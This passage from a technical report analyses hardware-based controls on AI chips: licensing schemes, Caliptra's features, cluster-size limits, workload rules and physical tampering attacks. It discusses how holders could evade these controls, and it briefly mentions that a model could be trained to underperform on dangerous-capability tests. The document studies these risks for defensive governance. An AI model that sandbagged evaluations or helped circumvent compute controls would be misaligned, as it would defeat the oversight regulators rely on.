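2. The owner forwards the request to the licensing authority. A data centre without an internet connection can send it on a storage device.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a short file containing the chip's identity, the nonce and an allowance of time or computation. This file is the licence.
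4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key and confirms that the identity and nonce match its request.
5. The chip adds the allowance to its balance and discards the nonce.
6. The chip deducts use from the balance as it works, and slows down or stops when the balance reaches zero.

The signature prevents the owner from writing their own licences. The chip's identity stops them from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the nonce stops them from using it twice on the same chip.

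A new chip has a balance of zero, so at first power-on it can only request a licence. Chips stolen from a warehouse therefore won't compute. The owner of a chip in use can install the next licence before the current one expires, so work continues without a break. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops at expiry.

Power cuts are harder to handle. Suppose a chip loses power ten days into a 30-day licence. If it saved its balance in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an old copy, as with a meter's total. The simplest safe rule is to start with a balance of zero at every power-on, but the owner then loses the remaining 20 days and needs a new licence after each power cut.

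### Petrie's firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gave the first detailed design for existing chips. The design numbers the licences instead of using a nonce. At start-up, the chip checks its memory for a licence with a higher number than any it has used. It records the new number, adds the licence's allowance and starts work. The owner can load several licences in advance and restart the chip without contacting the authority, but still forfeits the unused part of the current licence each time the chip powers off.

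The allowance is a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, just under a week of continuous running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. A cycle count measures how long the chip has run rather than how much useful work it has done, which is enough for a design that only has to enable or disable the chip.

The design requires three hardware features:

- **Firmware verification** stops the owner from loading firmware that skips the licence check.
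- **Rollback protection** stops the owner from returning to genuine firmware that predates licensing.
- **Secure non-volatile memory** keeps its contents without power and resists changes by the owner. It holds the chip's identity and the number of the last licence used.

If a chip lacks suitable memory for recording used licences, it can send the authority a request with a nonce at each start-up instead.

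Petrie infers from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 has all three features, though the brief doesn't show how much secure memory is free. Petrie also gives a rough estimate of three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, so suitable chips could have licensing within a year.

That estimate mainly covers engineering. Owners of chips already sold would also have to install an update that restricts their own hardware. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future export approvals. These measures would not affect chips that smugglers already hold, because the smugglers could keep the old firmware. Two years later, Ansari still counted enforcement built into hardware among the least mature governance mechanisms.

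The design also depends on the firmware having no serious bugs, because an owner could refuse the update that blocks a flawed release. An owner might also find a way to run programs without triggering the firmware's checks of use against the allowance. Petrie proposes tying these checks to operations that the chip performs often and are hard to disable.

The design's acknowledged weakness is physical attacks, such as a holder tampering with the wires that carry the meter's signal. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

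### Off-switches inside the computing circuits

A firmware check is a single mechanism for an attacker to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of licence-checking blocks into the chip, using the small circuits described earlier as a possible meter. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own balance. It also performs a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. When its balance reaches zero, it stops doing that work and the chip's results become useless. To run the chip without licences, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits inside them.

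The main version of the block contains the authority's public key but no secrets, so reading its contents doesn't help an attacker. An ordinary, untrusted controller on the chip can collect the nonces and deliver the licences, because an altered licence would fail the signature check.

Each nonce is a random 128-bit number. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

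Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip, so that one flaw doesn't disable every block. Some blocks could use a counter instead of a random number generator, whose quality is hard to verify. About 2,000 antifuses (memory cells that can be written only once) would be enough for daily licences over five years.

Other blocks could work without cryptography. The authority and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce would determine which 50 of them each licence had to contain. After 100 licences, the holder would have seen up to half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next licence. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year with a one-second delay per guess. That estimate may be too high, because if the holder could get a new nonce after each failed guess, some nonces would select mostly known bits, and a forgery would take about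 three weeks on average.

Embedded blocks can't be added to existing chips, and a firmware update can't repair a fault in the blocks' circuits. Petrie acknowledges that such a fault could prevent legitimate use. The blocks also need to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip. Operators of isolated data centres may object, since someone could hide stolen data in what looks like random numbers.

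### Which steps Caliptra could perform

Caliptra has most of the cryptography that licensing needs, but little of the rest.

| Step | What Caliptra has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the chip | A unique key with the manufacturer's certificate | Nothing |
| Generate a nonce | A random number generator | Firmware that requests licences |
| Check the licence | A signature-checking service | Firmware that holds the authority's key and applies the licence's terms |
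| Deduct use | Nothing | A protected meter |
| Remember used licences | Fuse counters for firmware versions | Lasting memory for licence numbers |
| Apply an expiry date | A timer | A trusted source of the date |
| Slow or stop the chip | GO wires, which permit firmware to run | A connection to the computing circuits |

Other components can request random numbers and signature checks from Caliptra through its mailbox. CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt Caliptra's code unmodified, so the licence rules would probably go into the firmware of the MCU or another controller. That firmware would supply the authority's public key and act on the result of Caliptra's signature check. A holder who took control of the firmware could ignore the result.

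Before renewing a chip's licence, the authority could require an attestation report showing that the chip had started with approved firmware and that debugging was off. Petrie also wants evidence that older firmware can no longer run. Caliptra's certificates already provide this evidence for Caliptra's own firmware, but the chip maker would have to add it for licensing firmware elsewhere on the chip.

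### Remembering used licences

Numbered licences need a record that survives a power cut, and Caliptra would have to keep that record in fuses. Its firmware version counters may have as few as 64 steps, though CHIPS Alliance's fuse map for version 2.1 gives the main counter 128 bits. The table shows how long counters of different sizes would last if each licence used one step.

| Licence length | 64 steps | 128 steps | 2,000 steps |
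|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 years 4 months | 10 years 8 months | 167 years |
| One week | 15 months | 2 years 5 months | 38 years |
| One day | 2 months | 4 months | 5 years 6 months |

Power cuts would shorten these times, because each cut forces the chip to start a new licence. With monthly licences and 12 power cuts a year, a 64-step counter would last about 2 years 8 months.

Licences couldn't share the existing counter, because each step raises the lowest firmware version the chip accepts. The chip would soon reject its own firmware unless the vendor kept signing versions with higher numbers. A chip maker could add a separate set of fuses for licences in a new design. For existing chips, Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of fuse bits might be unused.

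Flash memory can store much larger numbers, but it wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. That would also preserve the unused part of a licence. The memory would need protection from the owner, perhaps a secure enclosure.

The record could also sit outside the accelerator, in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on the motherboard. Caliptra already supports part of this arrangement. According to CHIPS Alliance, a TPM can hold a secret and release it only if Caliptra lets the server use a particular key. The TPM would also need a counter that only goes up, because the owner could restore an old copy of the record even if its contents were secret. The chip would have to use a nonce to confirm that each reply was new and came from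 the right TPM.

Firmware updates complicate this method because Caliptra derives the key partly from the sequence of firmware versions since power-on. A chip that starts with version A and then updates to version B will have a different key after it restarts directly with B. The chip can calculate the new key in advance and have the TPM accept it, but if the power fails first, an honest owner could lose access to the licence record.

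Generating a new nonce at each power-on avoids all these storage problems. Caliptra's random number generator would be sufficient for this, and the chip could keep the nonce and its balance in ordinary working memory. However, the owner has to reach the authority after every power cut.

### Telling the time without a trusted clock

A licence that expires on June 30 depends on the date, unlike a licence for a number of clock cycles. Caliptra's certificates contain dates, but none comes from a clock. The certificate for the LDevID key is always valid from January 1, 2023 to the end of 9999. Caliptra copies the dates in the firmware keys' certificates from the signed firmware manifest, where the owner's dates take precedence over the vendor's.

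CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's processor timer registers for "precise timing tasks". These can measure how long the chip has been on. The specification describes no clock that keeps the date, so after a power cut, Caliptra can't determine whether it was off for a minute or a year.

A chip maker could add a battery-powered clock. O'Gara and colleagues note that it would have to resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply. The battery would also have to last through shipping and storage, and the clock would still need a trustworthy starting time. Intel tells developers who use its protected clock that their applications must first get the time from a trusted source.

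The licensing authority could be that source. It signs its reply after the chip generates the nonce, so it can include the current date. The chip can then count forward from that date with its timer until the power goes off. The chip should also discard an unanswered nonce after an hour or so. Otherwise the owner could hold back a reply dated June 1 until July 1, and the chip's date would be a month behind. The holder must also be unable to slow the timer.

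Nonces also limit stockpiling. With numbered licences, an owner could save unused ones and keep a chip running for months after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie would require the owner to prove that a chip had used its earlier licences before receiving more. If the chip accepts only one nonce at a time, the owner can hold at most one unused licence for it.

### The kill-switch objection

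Nvidia objected to hardwired kill switches in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator announced an investigation into whether the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, Nvidia called such a switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia said phone-finding software is different because it is optional and the user controls it.

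Part of this objection concerns secret access, which offline licensing doesn't need. The design can be public, and the chip doesn't have to accept any shutdown command. The part about control is much harder to answer, because whoever issues the licences can stop the chips by refusing to renew them, and the owner can't override that decision. A foreign buyer would be paying for hardware that works only while the issuer, possibly another country's government, keeps approving it.

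Nvidia also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch. With licensing, a hacker who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the restrictions but wouldn't shut anything down. Destroying every copy of the key could permanently disable chips with embedded blocks, because the matching public key is built into their circuits. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could recover from either attack by issuing an update with a new key.

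Petrie recommends keeping backups of the signing keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would also help. If any two of three organisations can approve a licence, one stolen key isn't enough to produce one, and the chips can keep running if one organisation loses its key or refuses to sign. Requiring all three signatures would mean a thief needs three keys, but it would also let any one organisation stop every chip. Petrie argues that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they may have a commercial interest in the decision, though they could distribute the approved licences.

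Network failures are a more ordinary danger. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days, so the owner has time to restore the connection or send the request by satellite or on a storage device. This doesn't help if the power also fails during the outage and the chip's balance resets to zero when it restarts. Numbered licences are safer in that case because the owner can keep a spare.

Rare faults also matter more in large clusters. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of failing to renew its licence on time, a cluster of 10,000 chips would average about one failure a day. A single stopped chip can interrupt a training run that depends on every chip in the cluster. Renewing licences well before they expire would leave time to fix most of these faults.

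The chip could also slow down when its license expires instead of stopping. O'Gara and colleagues suggest restricting one function, such as memory transfers, and leaving the others alone. An honest owner could then save work and keep essential services running. But the reduced speed must be low enough to deter smugglers. At 10% of normal speed, 10,000 unlicensed chips would do as much work as 1,000 licensed ones.

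Longer licences and milder slowdowns protect honest owners from accidents, but they let smugglers get more use from a diverted chip. An authority could vary the terms with the risk, giving an established domestic cloud company several months of licences in advance and requiring weekly renewal for chips exported to places where diversion is common. The domestic company would face fewer accidental shutdowns, but in an emergency its chips could keep running for months after the authority stopped issuing licences.

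## Enforced limits on workloads and on cluster size

A licence determines whether a chip may run, while an enforced limit restricts what it does as it runs. A manufacturer can fix a chip's top speed at the factory without having to monitor the chip afterwards. But limits on connections and workloads depend on data that constantly moves in and out of the chip, so the component that enforces them must monitor or control that data while the chip runs.

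High data rates make this difficult. An H100 exchanges data with its own memory at about 3,000 gigabytes per second, with other GPUs over NVLink at up to 900, and with the rest of the server over PCIe at up to 128. Caliptra, by contrast, receives commands one at a time through a mailbox.

### Limiting which chips can connect

To train a large model, developers usually give each group of chips different examples. Each group calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. A step may take only seconds, so slow links between the groups would leave the chips idle most of the time. Running a finished model needs much less outside traffic, because a small group of chips can hold the whole model and only users' questions and the answers have to pass in and out of the group.

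The 2024 RAND study by Kulp and colleagues proposed a mechanism called "fixed set", in which a chip communicates at high speed only with a set list of other chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, turned this into a rule on maximum cluster size. Combined with the encrypted links that Petrie and Aarne later described, the rule would work as follows, with trusted hardware beside each chip carrying out the steps:

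1. Each chip starts with only a very slow connection to every other chip.
2. The operator submits a list of the chips that should form a group.
3. The chips confirm that they all have the same list and that their combined speed is below the limit.
4. Each chip generates a random session key and sends it to the others on the list, encrypted with their public keys.
5. Circuits on each link encrypt outgoing data with the session key and decrypt incoming data. A chip outside the group could receive the data but not read it.
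6. Each chip keeps its traffic with everything outside the group below a low cap.

The chips could also send the list to an outside authority for approval, so the authority would know about every cluster before the cluster started work. O'Gara and colleagues note that encrypted links also protect models from theft during training, so operators may want them anyway.

Encryption keeps outsiders off the fast links, but the cap has to cover every other route. Otherwise, the operator could copy data over PCIe to the server and send it on through the server's network card. Petrie and Aarne also list a possible attack in which hidden bridge devices join supposedly separate clusters. If every chip applies the cap to all traffic outside its group, a bridge can't carry data faster than the cap allows.

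The list can't be completely fixed, because hardware fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a group of 128 chips would have one about every two weeks. Not every interruption requires a new chip, but the operator needs some way to replace a failed one. The remaining chips would then need new session keys, and the removed chip would have to delete its old keys before joining another group. Otherwise, it could link the two groups.

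Petrie and colleagues suggest two exceptions to the cap. A group could make fast backups that only it could decrypt. The trusted hardware could also lift the cap for a workload that a regulator had signed, such as running a model already known to be safe.

### How slow the outside links must be

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection just large enough for text. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to the data centre.

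At the speed used in the metering example, a group of 128 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year. One group would therefore need more than 60 years for a training run of 10^26 operations. But 62 groups could finish it in a year if they could work together efficiently, so the limit depends on preventing them from doing so.

The table uses an invented example in which several groups train a model with 100 billion parameters. Each step takes 10 seconds, and each exchange between groups involves 200 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. The calculation assumes the chips wait during each exchange.

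| Speed between groups | Time per exchange | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB per second, as with NVLink | 0.2 seconds | 2% slower | Almost no effect |
| 1 GB per second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 21 times as long | 4% slower |
| 1 MB per second | 2.3 days | 20,000 times as long | 41 times as long |

A cap of 1 gigabyte per second would stop the usual training method but would barely slow one that exchanges data every 500 steps. Google DeepMind introduced one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated changes. *Streaming DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2025) sends the changes in parts, continues training during the exchange and uses fewer bits per number. On models with up to a few billion parameters, this reduced the required bandwidth about a hundredfold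 while keeping similar quality.

Also in 2025, the company Prime Intellect used computers around the world to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. The attempts are mostly text, so chips could produce them even if their connections were only fast enough to send text. But the chips would still need regular copies of the updated model, and a tight cap on connection speed would delay those copies.

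These models were much smaller than the largest ones, so the results don't show that slow links would be enough for frontier training. But developers have already worked around a milder restriction. Petrie and Aarne describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek, unable to buy H100s because of export controls, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have about half the NVLink bandwidth of the H100. In 2026, Ansari still counted distributed training among the main threats to governance based on computing power.

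A cap of 1 megabyte per second would be much harder to evade. In the example, the run would still take 11 times as long even if the groups sent 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. The groups could exchange data less often, but model quality tends to fall if they wait too long. The cap would still leave room for text, since a group producing 100,000 word fragments per second, at four bytes each, would send 0.4 megabytes per second.

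A cap this tight would seriously hamper work with video or large scientific datasets. Loading a model would also take days if the cap applied at every moment, so Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging it over several days. An average of 1 megabyte per second over three days allows 259 gigabytes, so an operator could load a 200-gigabyte model quickly but would then have little left for other traffic until the period ended.

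Smaller groups also strengthen the limit by restricting the size of the model that can be trained. With DiLoCo, each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough for at most 640 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the chips also have to store intermediate results. Eight H100s could hold at most 40 billion. Splitting one copy between groups would allow larger models, but the groups would then have to exchange data during every training step.

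Petrie and colleagues recommend setting the group size cautiously, because better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for a given capability. They also see little point in a limit smaller than the groups people could build from chips without the mechanism. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres if many sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a model together.

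### Rules about the work itself

A connection limit applies to harmless and dangerous work alike. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the hardware distinguish between workloads. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that there be no technically workable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

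The design centers on the guarantee processor described under metering, which shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator. All data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the interlock, where the guarantee processor can read, encrypt or block them. Encrypted links let guarantee processors on different chips exchange trustworthy information. Because the interlock controls everything that enters and leaves, the guarantee processor depends less on details of the accelerator's internal design, which chip makers usually keep secret.

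The interlock could sit beside the accelerator's memory, where it could observe the most data but would have to handle about 3,000 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which handles about 100 gigabytes per second and is easier to replace. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. But in Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink without using the network cards, so an interlock on the network card could not observe or limit traffic within that group. It could read the GPUs' memory over PCIe, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings.

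A single accelerator in a huge training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications, so seeing its data isn't enough to understand the workload. Petrie and Aarne mainly propose that the developer's software declare each operation and data transfer as it happens. The guarantee processors would check these declarations and combine them into a record of the whole computation. A complete plan submitted in advance would be easier to check, but many models choose their next operation based on the data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, selects 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes.

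To catch false declarations, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it roughly the computing power of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat about one operation in 192. An operator who falsified *n* operations would then escape detection with this probability:

```
(191 / 192)^n
```

The chance is 59% for 100 false declarations and 0.5% for 1,000, assuming that the operator can't predict the sample and that the guarantee processor reads the real inputs and results. Repeating declared operations doesn't reveal undeclared ones, so the guarantee processor would also have to account for the rest of the accelerator's time.

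### Examples of rules

The simplest FlexHEG rule is a cap on the computation used to train a model. The guarantee processors already need the chip-by-chip tallies described under metering. Before an accelerator combined results from several others, its guarantee processor would check the total computation and block the operation if that total would exceed the cap.

A developer could try to evade the cap by finishing one run, moving the model outside the system and bringing it back disguised as new training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors inspect outside data, or that the guarantee processor accept it only after a delay. The developer would publish a hash of the data, and the guarantee processor would check that the hash was old enough. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten consecutive runs and nine delays totaling 27 months. The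 guarantee processor could let in small amounts of unexplained data without a delay if it kept a running total.

Petrie and colleagues also describe rules that depend on a model's abilities. Once training had used a certain amount of computation, the guarantee processor could require an automated test for dangerous capabilities before allowing training to continue. But a developer might train a model to do badly on the test, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls preventing this a very difficult open problem.

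Another rule would control where a finished model can run. The guarantee processor would release the model only in encrypted form, and only approved chips with the same mechanism could decrypt it. This would make the model harder to steal and keep its safeguards in place. Like Caliptra's protection for storage drives, the rule would rely on withholding a key, and the processor wouldn't need to determine what the model is doing.

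A chip can't enforce some rules at all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. David Dalrymple's original plan for FlexHEG was for chips to enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, without reporting anything to an authority. The 2025 report concludes that this is probably infeasible for early versions, partly because developers can't yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check. It gives equal weight to a version that only produces evidence of compliance and leaves enforcement to people.

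### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties sign them. Under an international agreement, four out of five governments might have to sign. Changing one number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing all the software, and an update could also change who signs later updates.

Updates can be voluntary if the hardware only produces evidence, because each report includes the version of the rules it used. But if the hardware enforces the rules, an operator could avoid a stricter one by declining the update. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine the rules with licences that require a minimum version. With three-month licences, an operator could put off a new rule for up to three months.

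Under this arrangement, a political dispute could shut down the chips. If four of five governments had to approve each version, two could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. If the chips also had to install a new version every three months, the same two governments could stop all of them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as the limit on cluster size. That would also protect owners from increasingly restrictive updates. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a security flaw in the permanent version, nobody could force operators to replace it.

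Dalrymple's plan included permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on updates that make chips report to a government. Enforcing these limits would require an unchangeable program that could recognise a backdoor or a hidden reporting requirement in any future update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says this is most likely infeasible, at least at first.

### Cost and prototypes

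Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by assuming about 75 simple operations per byte and comparing the total with an H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

```
share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)
```

This gives about 3% for all NVLink traffic, 11% for all memory traffic and 0.5% for all PCIe traffic. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption without taking time from the accelerator, so these figures are a better guide to the extra hardware and power needed than to the loss of speed. The circuits can also prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, which would keep delays short.

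A guarantee processor with the power of one Blackwell computing unit would add about another 0.5%. With NVLink encryption, the total is roughly 4%, excluding the cost of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate cost increases of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. If costs rose in proportion to the extra hardware, the design would be affordable under regulation but probably too expensive for companies to adopt voluntarily.

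These are calculations, not measurements. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on an open-source demonstration unit made from standard parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet all the security requirements. The later prototype described under metering measures power and doesn't test whether an interlock can inspect and block data at full speed.

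### Where Caliptra would fit

The table compares Caliptra, one of the suggested starting points for a guarantee processor, with the main features that Petrie and Aarne want in a network-card version of that processor.

| Feature of the guarantee processor | What Caliptra has |
|---|---|
| Proof of identity | A unique key with the manufacturer's certificate |
| Verified start-up and rollback protection | Both, for its own firmware and, in subsystem mode, for other firmware |
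| Random numbers and quantum-resistant signatures | Both, from version 2.0 |
| Approval of updates by several parties | Signatures from a vendor and an owner only |
| Storage for months of records | None |
| Encryption at 100 gigabytes per second or more | None at that speed |
| Access to passing data and accelerator memory | None |
| Enough computing power to repeat some of the accelerator's work | One small 32-bit processor |

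Caliptra could serve as the guarantee processor's root of trust. In subsystem mode, it would check the guarantee processor's firmware and rules before letting the firmware start. Other chips could then use Caliptra's certificates to check which rules were in force before forming a cluster. The existing rollback counters would be large enough to track rule changes, since even a 64-step counter would last 16 years if the rules changed every three months.

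If several governments had to approve updates, either Caliptra's firmware would need a new signature check or the vendor would have to sign each update only after enough governments had approved it. The second option requires no change to Caliptra, but the governments would have to trust the vendor.

A connection limit would use Caliptra in a similar way. Caliptra could prove each chip's identity, sign the messages that set up session keys, and record the firmware that controls the links. Other circuits would have to encrypt the traffic and enforce the limit. The H100 can already encrypt PCIe traffic in its confidential computing mode.

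In both designs, Caliptra's report would show that the right firmware had started but not that all the accelerator's data passed through the part running it. An accelerator with an extra, unmonitored connection could produce the same report. Petrie and colleagues warn that if the guarantee processor is on a separate chip, someone could divert accelerators before a factory added it. They suggest pairing the two cryptographically so that the accelerator works only with its own guarantee processor. A Caliptra block inside the accelerator could check the guarantee processor's signature at start-up and release the accelerator's firmware only if the signature was valid. To stop someone from removing the guarantee processor later, the accelerator would have to repeat the check while running.

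## Physical tampering by the chip's own holder

Metering, location checks, licences and enforced limits all need a chip that keeps its private key secret and runs its firmware correctly. The chip's holder can attack both the key and the firmware with physical tools. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from other people, whereas governance has to treat users as possible attackers.

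A chip's holder has years to tamper with it, whereas a thief in a warehouse may have a few hours. The holder also controls the chip's power and cooling, and can practise on spare chips with nobody watching. If the holder is a government, it may have a well-equipped semiconductor laboratory too.

Not every holder would go that far. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification from Aarne and colleagues, to which the table adds likely examples.

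| Setting | Spending on attacks | Attitude to being caught | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Very keen to avoid it | A large domestic cloud company |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Wants to avoid it | A state secretly breaking a treaty |
| Openly adversarial | Very large | Indifferent | A state using smuggled chips |

Seals and inspections can deter a cloud company or a treaty member from tampering, because either would fear being caught. A state that already uses smuggled chips isn't deterred by that risk, so the chip itself has to withstand the attack.

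### What Caliptra's threat model covers

CHIPS Alliance assumes that a physical attacker has unrestricted access to the outside of the chip, including its pins and connectors. The important distinction is whether the attacker also opens the package.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Caliptra's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Disturbs the chip, for example through its power supply or temperature, so that it makes a mistake | In scope; countermeasures are a strong recommendation |
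| Power and electromagnetic analysis | Measures power use or emissions to infer a secret | In scope; countermeasures are a strong recommendation |
| Invasive attack | Opens the package or removes layers of the chip | Out of scope |

A later passage says more firmly that Caliptra "shall" implement countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis. But the specification leaves physical design to the chip maker, which has to build listed defences such as shielded fuses and monitoring for abnormal operating conditions. An attestation report doesn't show how well these defences work, so a regulator would have to test samples of each product.

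Caliptra's developers expect some natural protection against power analysis, because the rest of the chip is much larger and its activity obscures Caliptra's signals. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires countermeasures only against "extremely resourceful attackers". A government that held the chip could well fit that description, and it would also control how busy the rest of the chip was.

Researchers have questioned one of these countermeasures. Caliptra 2.x makes its quantum-resistant signatures with a circuit called Adams Bridge. Masking, a standard defence, splits secret values into random parts so that measuring one part reveals nothing useful. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) explains that Adams Bridge masks only some operations and relies partly on shuffling the order of the others.

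*The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) lists three independent analyses of the Adams Bridge circuit. In two of them, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh ran a power-analysis experiment on the first release, and Saarinen reviewed its design. Saarinen found that the circuit did not split the signing key as full masking requires. Caliptra's certificates also carry a conventional signature, so a weakness in Adams Bridge alone would not let an attacker forge a certificate if the verifier checks both signatures.

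### What a holder gains from a stolen key

CHIPS Alliance gives priority to stopping attacks that copy a chip's secrets and leave the chip working, because the attacker could then impersonate the chip unnoticed. The secrets come from the fuses, so the specification is meant to ensure that nobody can read the fuses without ruining the chip. A thief in the supply chain would then have to secretly replace the ruined chip with a counterfeit, which is much harder.

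If a holder could copy the secrets without ruining the chip, another machine could answer location checks in the chip's place and sign understated usage totals. All of Caliptra's later keys derive from secrets in the fuses, so the holder could also issue certificates for approved firmware that the chip wasn't running. The signatures would all be valid, so a regulator couldn't use them to detect the fraud. Caliptra can't renew the IDevID key, so a regulator that discovered the theft would have to stop trusting that chip's reports permanently.

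A holder gains much less by destroying a chip to get its key. The holder can still use the key to answer location checks, but the chip can no longer do any work that the holder might want to hide.

The exception is a scheme that sends secrets to any approved chip. Suppose a developer releases an encrypted model only to chips with a guarantee processor. A holder could extract the key from one of these chips, even if doing so ruins the chip, then use the key to request the model and decrypt it outside the protected hardware. The holder might accept that loss because the model could be worth far more than the chip.

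The key that unscrambles the fuse seed is built into the circuit design, so every chip of that design contains the same key. CHIPS Alliance expects such shared keys to lose all their value within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can take one chip apart to find the key without alerting anyone. Once the key is known, the seed's protection depends on how hard it is to read each chip's fuses.

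A stolen identity key doesn't help a holder forge licences, because the chip accepts only licences signed by the licensing authority. To run the chip without a licence or beyond an enforced limit, the holder has to change what it does, by making it skip a check or altering its circuits.

### Audits of Caliptra

Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023, before the release of version 1.0. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, describe a 30-person-day review of the source code of the boot ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. The hardware design was not formally in scope, though the auditors consulted it where necessary. They did not test a physical chip.

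They reported 26 findings, none of them critical: two of high severity, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One of the high-severity flaws could have let a malicious component elsewhere on the chip get unsigned firmware past Caliptra's check. The other could have made Caliptra sign a report with a different key from the one in its certificate. By October 13, 2023, the Caliptra team had fixed everything except one informational item, whose risk it accepted.

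The audit was less reassuring about fault injection. Caliptra's defence consisted of extra software checks and random delays, which covered only part of the boot ROM and none of the later firmware. During retesting, the auditors found that some checks offered limited protection, and the team strengthened them.

Kisliakov and colleagues warn that software defences only make each attempt less likely to succeed, while an attacker who has the device can keep trying. For example, if each attempt took one second and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the attacker would succeed after about 28 hours on average. The auditors recommended adding hardware defences, such as sensors that detect abnormal voltage.

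Microsoft mentions other independent reviews under the Open Compute Project's security review programme (S.A.F.E.), and formal verification by outside firms. Outsiders may not be able to read all of these reviews because, according to NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To*, S.A.F.E. reviewers publish nothing unless the device's vendor asks them to.

More recent searches have relied on automated tools. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to find bugs in Caliptra. The agents also looked for missing defences against physical attacks, but the researchers did not carry out such attacks. In a press release on SemiWiki, the company Caspia reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority items in Caliptra's hardware code. Caspia was promoting its own analysis tool, and such tools can raise false alarms.

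In August 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed a medium-severity flaw in the version 2.1 boot ROM. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an attacker who already controlled the MCU's firmware could change Caliptra's firmware after the signature check, and attestation would still report the approved version. Chips already made with that ROM will keep the flaw.

None of these reviews measures how well a finished chip resists physical attack. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes an independent laboratory's fault-injection and side-channel experiments on OpenTitan. Caliptra would need such tests for each product, because every manufacturer builds the design into a different chip. The tests could be added to the trademark audit that a product must pass before its maker can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*.

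### Attacks on data centre attestation in 2025 and 2026

Physical attacks have defeated attestation on other processors. For confidential computing, Intel and AMD server processors encrypt customers' data in memory and sign attestation reports, but the threat models have always excluded physical attacks (Keysight, 2025). Two research teams defeated both the encryption and the attestation with equipment costing between $50 and $1,000, in attacks they called WireTap and Battering RAM.

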